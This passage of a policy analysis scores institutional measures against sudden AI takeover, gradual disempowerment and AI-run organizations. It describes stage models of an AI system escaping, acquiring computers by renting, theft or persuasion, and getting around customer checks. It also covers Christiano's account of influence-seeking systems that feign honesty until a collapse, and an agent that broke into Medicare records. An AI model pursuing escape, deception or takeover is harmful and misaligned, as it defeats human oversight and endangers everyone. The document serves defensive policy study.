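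Australia did not require AI companies to report breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a requirement and acknowledged that notifying was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the OpenAI breach. One recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting, Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to require it. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would also create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties.

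The incident also exposed the legal gap around intent, since OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

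The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models do harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Under a similar UK offence, in force since 2011, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors of the AI offence would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. Companies might, however, pass the "reasonable steps" test with written policies that nobody applies. Courts could guard against that by examining what the company did after its last incident.

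### What accountability can do in each scenario

Legal accountability could help most with **AI-run organizations**. Their owners usually want to keep their money and their officers want to stay out of court, so both have reasons to supervise or replace the agents. Strict liability with full insurance would probably do more than trying to prove that someone had a guilty mind. A responsible officer with real power to stop the agents could also act before harm occurs.

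In a **gradual loss of control**, the law can address particular harms, such as an unlawful debt or a poisoned well, but it is much less able to address the wider loss of control. If a town's businesses, newspapers and schools each hand more decisions to AI without breaking a rule, nobody has an obvious wrong to sue over, and each organization can say that its own contribution was tiny. Requiring organizations to keep responsible people in their posts might slow the process, because the requirement applies whether or not anyone can prove harm.

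Liability can help prevent a **sudden takeover** only by making the people who build and release AI systems more careful beforehand. The prospect of paying damages gives them too little reason for care, because even the largest developer could not pay for the loss of humanity's future, and no court would be left to award damages after a successful takeover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an incident that cost $1 million also carried a one in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage, a court could charge the developer another $100 million for that risk. The proposal works only if judges can estimate such chances and smaller accidents happen first.

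The threat of a penalty has even less effect on the AI system itself. It can't be imprisoned, and its owner pays any fine, which may not matter to the system. A court could order someone to delete it or seize its computers, but a system that expects to be beyond any court's reach by then has no reason to change its plans.

Slow courts make this worse. Suppose a system believes it has a 40% chance each year of escaping the law's reach for good. If a penalty takes four years to arrive, the system expects a 0.6⁴, or about 13%, chance of still being within reach, so a penalty it values at −100 points counts for only −13. If a regulator could suspend the system within a month, that chance would be about 96%, and a suspension it valued at −100 points would count for −96. Regulators would therefore gain more from being able to act quickly than from heavier punishments, though neither would deter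 a system that expected to escape within the month.

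## Whether the measures survive competition and declining human leverage

A regulator that can suspend an AI system within a month needs money, trained staff and a government that still wants it to act. A gradual loss of control could take away all three. This is the most serious problem with treating institutional measures as central in the slow scenarios, because those scenarios also weaken the institutions that would carry out the measures.

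### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues set out the problem in six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
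4. Where an economy or a state already rewards harm to people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The damage spreads from one system to another, since a rich industry can buy political influence and use it to become richer.
6. If many systems drift at once, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to stay alive.

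The second claim matters most. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and those officers may have relatives among the protesters. If AI systems replaced workers, soldiers and officials, citizens might keep the vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them.

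Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology spread by AI systems might not need human followers, so this safeguard could fail.

As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy. The order of events may matter, since Norway had built strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

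*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A measure that fails to stop the decline could therefore still help by preserving a way for people to regain influence.

### One staffing rule under pressure

Suppose a country requires its ten insurers to employ a total of 20,000 trained people to decide difficult claims. Each person costs $100,000 a year, and an AI system that could do the same work costs $60,000 a year (all figures invented). Repealing the rule would save the insurers $800 million a year. If the price of the AI system later fell to $5,000 a year, repeal would save them $1.9 billion a year, or $190 million each. The insurers would then gain more than twice as much from successful lobbying, even though the rule had not changed.

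The companies that sell the AI would also gain from repeal, and so would customers if the insurers passed on the savings. The savings come to about $48 for each of the 40 million customers, and the insurers could truthfully advertise that figure. The rule's main benefit is that somebody would notice if the AI began to reject honest claims, but nobody can estimate that benefit in dollars.

Richard Ngo describes this imbalance in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026). By autonomy he roughly means the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. Efficiency gains are quick and easy to count, while the benefits of autonomy appear later and mostly in a crisis. In one of his examples, the US moved so much manufacturing abroad that even most of its military supply chains came to depend on China. The post is about economic reasoning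 in general, and Ngo admits that people who reason this way have made some very good forecasts about AI. His argument explains why a cost-benefit study would probably favour repeal, but it does not show that the study would be wrong.

The rule would have more defenders if parliament passed it before the insurers dismissed the 20,000 employees. These employees have wages, votes and perhaps a union, and they would fight to keep the rule. If the insurers dismissed them first, most would have found other work or retired by the time parliament considered the rule, and few people would have a personal reason to campaign for it.

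The insurers could also keep their staff but let the AI make the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such a team can win customers by being more efficient, even if its work no longer reflects human values. An insurer with 2,000 employees who accept whatever the AI recommends would satisfy the rule without losing business to its rivals.

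#### Moving abroad

An insurer could move its claims office to a country without the rule. Parliament could then apply the rule to every policy sold to a resident, wherever the insurer decides the claims. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) take the same approach to taxing AI in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, which proposes a *token tax*, a surcharge on the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. The customer's country would collect it, so a company would not avoid the tax by moving its computers to a tax haven.

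This works best for a country whose market is too valuable for companies to leave. It helps exporters less. If the country's insurers also sell policies abroad, foreign rivals that employ no one can undercut them there. The government could exempt exports, but then the staff who handle foreign claims would lose their jobs.

A powerful country may also object. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, because many of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and note that the European Union passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite US opposition. But they also cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower taxes.

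#### Who pays for the government

Automation also changes where a government gets its money. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national output. If L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable work shrinks as the tax rises, then

maximum labour tax = L ÷ (1 + εL)

If ε is 0.5, an invented value, the most the government can raise from workers is about 46% of output when they receive 60% of income, but only about 10% when they receive 10%. The government would have to find the rest elsewhere, most likely from automated firms. If five firms each paid a tenth of the government's budget, any one of them could threaten to leave and take that tenth with it, a threat that a claims handler can't make. A finance minister forced to choose between the staffing rule and one of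 those firms would probably drop the rule.

A token tax would help with revenue but might do little for the 20,000 employees. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. An insurer that bought AI to replace its staff would presumably pay no tax on it, so it would have just as much reason to replace them.

The government could instead abandon the rule and pay the former staff an income from AI taxes. They could then pay their rent, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it replaces an economic problem with the problem of keeping the state acting in people's interests.

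### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Their proposals fall into four groups:

- *Measuring human influence.* Statisticians could record AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital. They could also track how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become.
- *Limiting AI's influence.* Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own and tax AI revenue progressively.
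- *Strengthening people's influence.* This includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
- *Aligning whole systems.* Researchers would study how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving human values, which is a much larger problem than aligning one model.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only some countries accept the cost, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argues in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that countries might even gain an advantage by restricting civil liberties. Unemployed citizens would have little leverage except activism, and a government that suppressed it could spend more on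 competing.

The paper says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though it also says people can still intervene. Its list is therefore better read as a research programme than as a set of tested policies. The measurements are the easiest to start but could mislead. If a government promised to keep laws short, for example, officials could move the complicated parts into regulations that nobody counts.

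### Would owners and leaders keep control?

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, accepts in his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own companies, land and shares. AI systems could invest this wealth for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people. Human customers would still decide which films and ideas made money.

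Davidson therefore expects power to pass to a small group of people, unless AI is misaligned. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He calls his notes very rough and does not base the estimate on a model.

Even if he is right, the insurers' shareholders could keep all their power and use it to get the staffing rule repealed. His reply also assumes that courts and governments will go on protecting property. In the comments, Kulveit answers that people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state than people who can work. Another defender of the paper gives the example of a pensioner, who might starve if she lost her pension, whereas someone who lost her savings but could still earn a wage would not.

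Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. A commenter objects that monarchs did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed after defying their assemblies. The history shows that an office can survive after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that the holder would not notice the loss.

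Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to warn their leaders in time to agree on limits. His critics reply that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for giving up control of their AI systems afterwards. Rivals may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from a deal that would benefit them all.

Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic than Davidson. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats the gradual handover as the default outcome, even if developers align each AI system with its user. Each user could have a good reason to delegate more, and nobody would be responsible for the combined effect.

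### Reasons the measures might last

*How to Count AIs* answers fears of disempowerment by pointing out that, for a time, people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. This answer holds only if they also still know what to ask for. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Sahoo argues that institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive and so use it less. People then lose the expertise to challenge AI decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. Voters could therefore keep all their current rights but be unable to use them well. Sahoo's argument is theoretical and depends on nobody paying to maintain that expertise.

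People may also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes accounts of gradual decline for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but they had little lasting success. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. In 2023, Hollywood writers won contractual limits on AI by going on strike, which worked because the studios needed them. Workers can count on that kind of leverage only until AI can do their work well enough.

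Slow adoption would give everyone more time. The delivery robots in Timothy B. Lee's example worked well but remained uncommon, which is a reason to expect slow adoption wherever machines must handle physical objects. Office work may change much faster, as it did at the software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The pace of change in a claims department would probably be closer to the software company's.

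Early rules can shape later ones because people build around them. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railways with different track widths by adopting one as the standard. Every mile of track that companies then laid made changing the standard more expensive. A staffing rule could work similarly if insurers designed their offices, training and computer systems around human decisions. But bad rules last for the same reason. If a country let AI systems own companies, thousands of contracts might soon depend on that law, making it harder to repeal.

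**AI advisers** are the most hopeful possibility, since they would give ordinary people some of the expertise that companies have. An adviser could read the bill to repeal the staffing rule and explain to a policyholder what she would lose in return for her $48. This works only if she can get a truthful adviser and listens to it. Davidson imagines this failing because customers prefer AI that flatters them, or because companies stop offering advisers that make their own products look bad. Political leaders already choose bad human advisers when good ones are available.

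Good advice could also leave people less able to manage without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI system. Under the paper's assumptions, as the system's influence grows, the person can secure less without its messages, even though her goals have not changed. This would hurt her if the system became unreliable or its owner withdrew it. The model does not estimate how large the effect would be for real people, but it would probably be smaller if the system taught its users how to check its claims.

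### Which measures cannot wait

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work until later. He argues that people will understand the problems better once they appear and may have powerful AI to help solve them. This argument is sound for problems that are easy to see and reverse. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI may decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority. Waiting for a clear sign would be especially dangerous in that setting.

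Whether to legislate now or wait also depends on how quickly the chance of passing a law declines. Suppose a staffing rule has a 60% chance of passing today and would prevent half the harm. In five years, a better version would prevent 80% of the harm but have only a 30% chance of passing. The expected reduction in harm is 30% now and 24% later, so parliament should act now. If the later chance were 50%, waiting would be better, with an expected reduction of 40%. Nobody has reliable estimates of the real figures.

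A practical way to decide when to introduce a measure is to ask what it needs to work. A measure that needs something automation removes, such as skilled staff, has to come early, while one that needs something automation supplies, such as detailed records or cheap inspection tools, can often wait.

| Measure | What it needs | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing and training | Skilled workers who can do the job and will defend the rule | Before firms dismiss them |
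| People in the police and army | Officers who can refuse an order | Before AI replaces them |
| Capital for every citizen | Voters whose work the state still needs | Before wages collapse |
| Measures of human influence | Figures from before the change | Now |
| Tax on AI use | A government that does not yet depend on AI firms | Pass the law early; raise the rate later |
| Detailed audits of AI decisions | Good records and inspection tools | Secure access to records early; set methods later |
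| Technical rules for each industry | Experience of real failures | Later |

Staffing is urgent because people cannot quickly rebuild lost skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) compares the loss to a debt, because an organization saves money now by using up abilities it will need later. If it takes eight years to train a senior claims handler, a law passed after the last one retires cannot produce a replacement for eight years, whatever its penalties.

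Davidson proposes capital for citizens, in which the state would give everyone money from AI taxes and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Assuming a 4% return for illustration, an income of $20,000 a year would require $500,000 per person. This income would not depend on a new vote every year. People would still depend on the state to protect their property, so the plan would be safest if it began while the state also depended on them.

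Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass AI taxes before governments lose the incentive to do so. They accept that auditors cannot yet reliably check how many tokens a company has used, and suggest phasing the tax in as AI profits grow. A government could therefore introduce the tax at a very low rate, when few companies would think it worth fighting, and raise the rate once better audits were available. Companies would still lobby against each increase, but the tax would already be in place.

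Early laws will contain mistakes, so parliament should review them regularly. If the staffing rule expired unless parliament renewed it, the insurers could end it just by delaying the vote, whereas a rule with no expiry date would stay in force until they won a vote to repeal it.

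## Scoring the measures against the three scenarios

Few governments could pass every urgent measure at once, so they need to know which would help most against each scenario. The table below applies the six-step test to all four families of measures. For a sudden takeover, the stages run from escape to survival afterwards. The slow scenarios need a different sequence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes one in which people hand important authority to AI systems, gradually lose their own power to direct events, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back.

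The last column rates the evidence that a measure would have the stated effect. "Moderate" means real organizations have used something similar against a similar problem. "Weak" means tests or past cases support only part of the claim, and "very weak" means only an argument supports it. No entry is rated "strong".

| Measure | Scenario | Stage affected | Effect | Main way it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
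| Refusing to cooperate | Sudden takeover | Money and access; survival afterwards | Delays; detects if people report requests | Helpers don't know whom they serve | Weak |
| Refusing to cooperate | Gradual loss of control | Handover of authority | Delays | Refusing costs people jobs or customers | Weak |
| Refusing to cooperate | AI-run organization | Human review | Detects | Automation removes the staff who could object | Weak |
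| Restricting deployment | Sudden takeover | Disabling opposition | Delays; prevents some attempts by weaker systems | The system breaks in | Weak |
| Restricting deployment | Gradual loss of control | Handover of authority | Delays; allows repair if people stay trained | Approval becomes routine | Weak |
| Restricting deployment | AI-run organization | Actions the AI can take alone | Prevents the largest single losses | Many small actions stay within the limits | Moderate |
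| Identity and financial controls | Sudden takeover | Computing power; money | Delays; detects | Stolen credentials or machines | Weak |
| Identity and financial controls | Gradual loss of control | Tracing a harm to an owner | Detects | Harmful agents can hold valid identifiers | Very weak |
| Identity and financial controls | AI-run organization | Records of who decided what | Detects | The organization passes every check | Weak |
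| Legal accountability | Sudden takeover | Decision to build or release the system | Prevents some careless releases | No developer could pay for the damage | Very weak |
| Legal accountability | Gradual loss of control | Recovery of lost authority | Allows repair of particular harms | Nobody has broken a rule | Weak |
| Legal accountability | AI-run organization | Supervision by owners and officers | Prevents; allows repair | The responsible officer is a figurehead | Moderate |

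Both "moderate" entries concern AI-run organizations, partly because these resemble ordinary firms. For years, regulators have capped trades and punished managers, but nobody has observed a takeover attempt from start to finish. A "weak" rating therefore means that the size of the effect is uncertain and could be large.

### Financial controls against a sudden takeover

The example below shows where such an entry comes from by applying the test to identity and financial controls against a moderately capable system. All the figures are invented, and money and computers count as one stage.

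1. **Stages.** The system escapes with probability 0.2, obtains money and computers, overcomes opposition with probability 0.05 and then keeps itself running with probability 0.5.
2. **Routes.** It can rent computers (0.6), steal machines (0.3) or persuade someone to host it (0.3). The chance that at least one of these works is 0.80.
3. **What the measure narrows.** Customer checks cut the chance of renting to 0.1, so the chance of passing the stage falls to 0.56. The probability of the whole scenario falls from 0.40% to 0.28%, a cut of about 30%.
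4. **Who carries it out.** The checks cost cloud companies money. If there is a 25% chance that the system finds a company that skips them, the cut shrinks to 23%.
5. **Effort to defeat it.** If the system can make three independent attempts at this stage, the cut shrinks to about 5%. If its first failure exposes it, the cut stays at 23%.
6. **Kind of effect.** The checks mostly delay the system. They prevent a takeover only if a failed attempt sets off an alarm and somebody then stops the system.

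The result depends heavily on how capable the system is and how many substitutes it has for renting. Suppose the checks cut a weak system's chance of renting from 0.3 to 0.02, and each substitute works with probability 0.1. Suppose also that they cut a vastly superior system's chance only from 0.95 to 0.7, and each substitute works with probability 0.8. The next table shows how much the checks reduce the risk of takeover at step 3, before allowing for careless companies or repeated attempts.

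| System | No substitutes | Two substitutes | Five substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Moderate | 83% | 30% | 9% |
| Vastly superior | 26% | 1% | Almost 0 |

The same law could therefore remove nearly all the risk or almost none of it. The two assumptions also tend to change together, because a more capable system can find more substitutes. As AI improves, the result is likely to move from the top left of the table towards the bottom right.

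Better evidence could replace some of the invented figures. Carlsmith suggests that testers check whether a system could complete a five-step escape by testing it on each step separately, so that no success gives it a real way out. The testers would need to be about as capable as the system, and even then they might miss a route it would find.

### An accountability law against organizational drift

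Drift has no single attempt to block, so the rate model suits it better. In a hypothetical shipping company, people make 80% of the important decisions and cannot recover control once their share falls to 20%. Without a law, AI systems take over the remaining human decisions at a continuous rate of 30% a year.

A new law makes a named officer liable for the company's decisions and requires her to keep staff who can take decisions back from AI systems. The law halves the rate of loss to 15%, and each year her staff take back 6% of the decisions AI systems hold. As before, the table varies the capability of the AI and the number of ways around the law. More capable AI doubles the rate of loss, with or without the law. The way around the law is to send half the decisions to an automated contractor that the law doesn't cover.

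| Assumptions (all invented) | Years to the point of no return, no law | Years with the law | Human share settles at, with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 4.6 | Never reached | 29% |
| More capable AI | 2.3 | 8.2 | 17% |
| Half the decisions can move to a contractor | 4.6 | 9.6 | 14% |
| Both | 2.3 | 3.9 | 8% |

The law prevents the loss of control in the first row and only delays it in the others. In the last row, the delay is about a year and a half, which could still help if a better law were already going through parliament.

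*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* simulates a similar pattern for governments, in which spending on visible crises drives the loss of expertise that Sahoo warns about. Without countermeasures, institutions reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Combining ways to contest decisions with guaranteed attention to high-impact problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it. Sahoo chose the parameters himself, so the simulation illustrates his argument but adds no evidence for it. He proposes protecting the capacity for repair directly, with prevention budgets that cannot be diverted to crises and a set of major decisions that people must deliberate on even when AI would be faster.

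The table also leaves out public resistance, the omission that *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes. In the shipping company, resistance would raise the rate of repair. If angry customers and shareholders pushed it from 6% to 10% in the "more capable AI" case, the human share would settle at 25%, and the law would again prevent the loss. But people might not notice the drift soon enough to get angry.

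### How slow dependence can end in a sudden loss

So far, each scenario has been scored separately, but one scenario can turn into another. Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how this can happen.

Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Once AI systems understand the world well enough, a system that wants influence will also score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Developers who reward systems for seeming honest and straightforward may only teach influence-seeking systems to seem that way. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He is somewhat reassured that training modifies successful systems gradually, because a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

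At first, the influence-seekers earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, so people rely on them more. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but people can still clean up afterwards. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the influence-seekers have less reason to behave well, because they can expect to gain more from whatever follows a collapse.

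An outside shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, would probably set off the collapse. A few systems fail in response, which makes the disturbance larger and exposes more systems to conditions they weren't trained on. Frightened people make it worse. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that nothing happens.

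Stix and colleagues call the period between the state of vulnerability and the trigger a suspended loss of control. During this period, people may not know why nothing has gone wrong yet, and every change in a system's permissions or where it is deployed is another chance for something to go wrong. Ten quiet years would be poor evidence of safety, because both accounts predict quiet years before the collapse.

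#### Why many systems might fail together

Christiano's collapse requires failures to spread or coincide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, cites figures that put three developers' combined share of the market for the underlying models at about 80%. A flaw in one of those models could quickly reach every application that uses it, although each developer offers several model families that may fail in different ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that similar agents share security weaknesses, which would let one attack work on all of them. When agents share a model, as Claudius and its AI boss did, their agreement can make a shared mistake look reliable, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

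Buying models from different developers may help less than hoped. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market situations. They set aside the part of each model's trading that corrected a wrong price and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more closely the remainders matched, and whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect.

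If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models, then the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second part stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Spreading decisions over 20 such models would therefore only halve the variance, whereas 20 independent models would cut it by 95%. A regulator that wants grid companies to fail independently might do better to make some of them use simple fixed rules or human planners.

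Ross and colleagues also simulated a market. With accurate information, AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. Then every trader received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the published estimate of the value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI systems, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. No trader had a harmful goal, so an ordinary false rumour could provide the kind of shock Christiano describes. However, the study's seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs, the market was artificial, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields would behave the same way.

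#### Which measures gain value

This changes the scores of measures that limit dependence, such as training staff to run essential services by hand and having them practise. Scored only against the stages of a sudden takeover, this measure does little, because it doesn't protect passwords or block payments. But suppose, with invented figures, that a severe shock has a 5% chance of happening each year and that an unprepared country fails to recover from half of such shocks. The country's chance of an unrecoverable collapse within 20 years is then about 40%. If trained staff and drills cut the failures to one in ten shocks, that chance falls to about 10%.

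Keeping AI out of critical systems and limiting how many companies may rely on one model both become more valuable for the same reason. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models with illustrative numbers to reach a similar conclusion, that backups, detection and the power to reverse an action deal with isolated faults, but only structural change reduces the risk everyone shares. Refusal also becomes more valuable, since people can refuse only while they still have the jobs. Customer checks and liability gain much less value, because a company can pass every check, pay every fine and still be unable to work without AI. Christiano warns that large-scale reductions in dependence might be very expensive.

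### Measures that get in each other's way

**Legal standing for AI systems** is meant to give them less reason to revolt, but it also lets them accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein think such rights would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful system could use them to gain so much power that it no longer feared a conflict or benefited from trade. They would attach duties to these rights, including logging how AI systems use computing power and sharing copies of their weights. They would also base the penalty for a breach on how much it helps a system become ungovernable, even if the breach has harmed nobody yet.

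These duties would do less about a gradual loss of control, in which thousands of law-abiding systems might together come to own most of the economy. If AI systems started with 1% of a country's wealth and theirs grew 15 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half of the country's wealth after about 31 years. A tax that cut the difference to five points would extend this to about 92 years, but it would also make peace less attractive to the AI systems.

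**Central registries** make agents easier to trace but give attackers one valuable target. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar weakness where critical functions all depend on a few cloud and model providers. Splitting the registry into ten makes forgery easier if a credential from any of them works everywhere, because an attacker needs to break into only one. If each registry has an independent 2% chance of a break-in each year, the yearly chance of at least one break-in is about 18%. Splitting helps only if each registry's credentials are valid in a limited area, such as banking, and even then an investigator has to search all ten.

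Stopping small accidents can remove the evidence that would persuade people to prevent large ones. Christiano expects that governments may not act until they see a clear warning, and that a society good at catching small failures may never have a medium-sized one. Regulators could reduce this problem by making companies report near misses, although such reports rarely persuade legislators as much as a disaster does.

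**Emergency shutdown** is harder to use when AI is deeply deployed. Carlsmith describes an army that sees signs of a takeover by its own AI systems in the middle of a war. It may still be able to switch them off, but the enemy would then invade. As with the roads agency, the legal power to shut systems down is of little use unless people can still do the systems' work.

### Spending a fixed budget

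Suppose a minister has $100 million a year to spend and can choose among four packages. The costs and effects are invented but roughly follow the scores above. "Slow failure" covers both gradual loss of control and AI-run organizations.

| Package | Cost | Cut in takeover risk | Cut in slow-failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks at banks and cloud companies | $40m | 20% | 2% |
| AI kept out of critical systems, with trained staff and drills | $50m | 15% | 15% |
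| Protected refusal and reporting | $10m | 5% | 5% |
| Responsible officers and audits | $50m | 2% | 25% |

Three combinations use the whole budget. To compare them, she divides ten points of risk between takeover and slow failure according to her beliefs, then multiplies each part by the share of that risk the packages leave. For example, checks, restrictions and refusal together leave 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 65%, of the takeover risk. In the last column, she expects any takeover to come from a vastly superior system, so the cuts in takeover risk fall to 1% for checks, 3% for restrictions and 1% for refusal.

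| Combination | Points left: takeover 8, slow failure 2 | Points left: takeover 2, slow failure 8 | Points left: takeover 8, slow failure 2, vastly superior system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, restrictions, refusal | **6.8** | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Restrictions, officers and audits | 7.9 | **6.8** | **8.9** |
| Checks, refusal, officers and audits | 7.4 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

The checks are the better purchase if takeover seems most likely, and the officers and audits are better if slow failure does. At even odds, the three combinations differ by only about 2%, so the choice matters little.

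In the last column, she still thinks takeover is four times as likely as slow failure, but she should now spend on the officers and audits, because hardly anything on her list would affect the takeover. She might do better to fund inspectors or diplomats, who aren't on the list but could stop anyone from building such a system.

Restrictions with trained staff are part of the best combination in every column. The calculation probably undervalues them, because it treats the two risks as separate and so omits the sudden collapse that long dependence makes possible. But if they cost $70 million instead of $50 million, she could not afford them alongside either of the larger packages, and on these figures she would drop them in all three cases.
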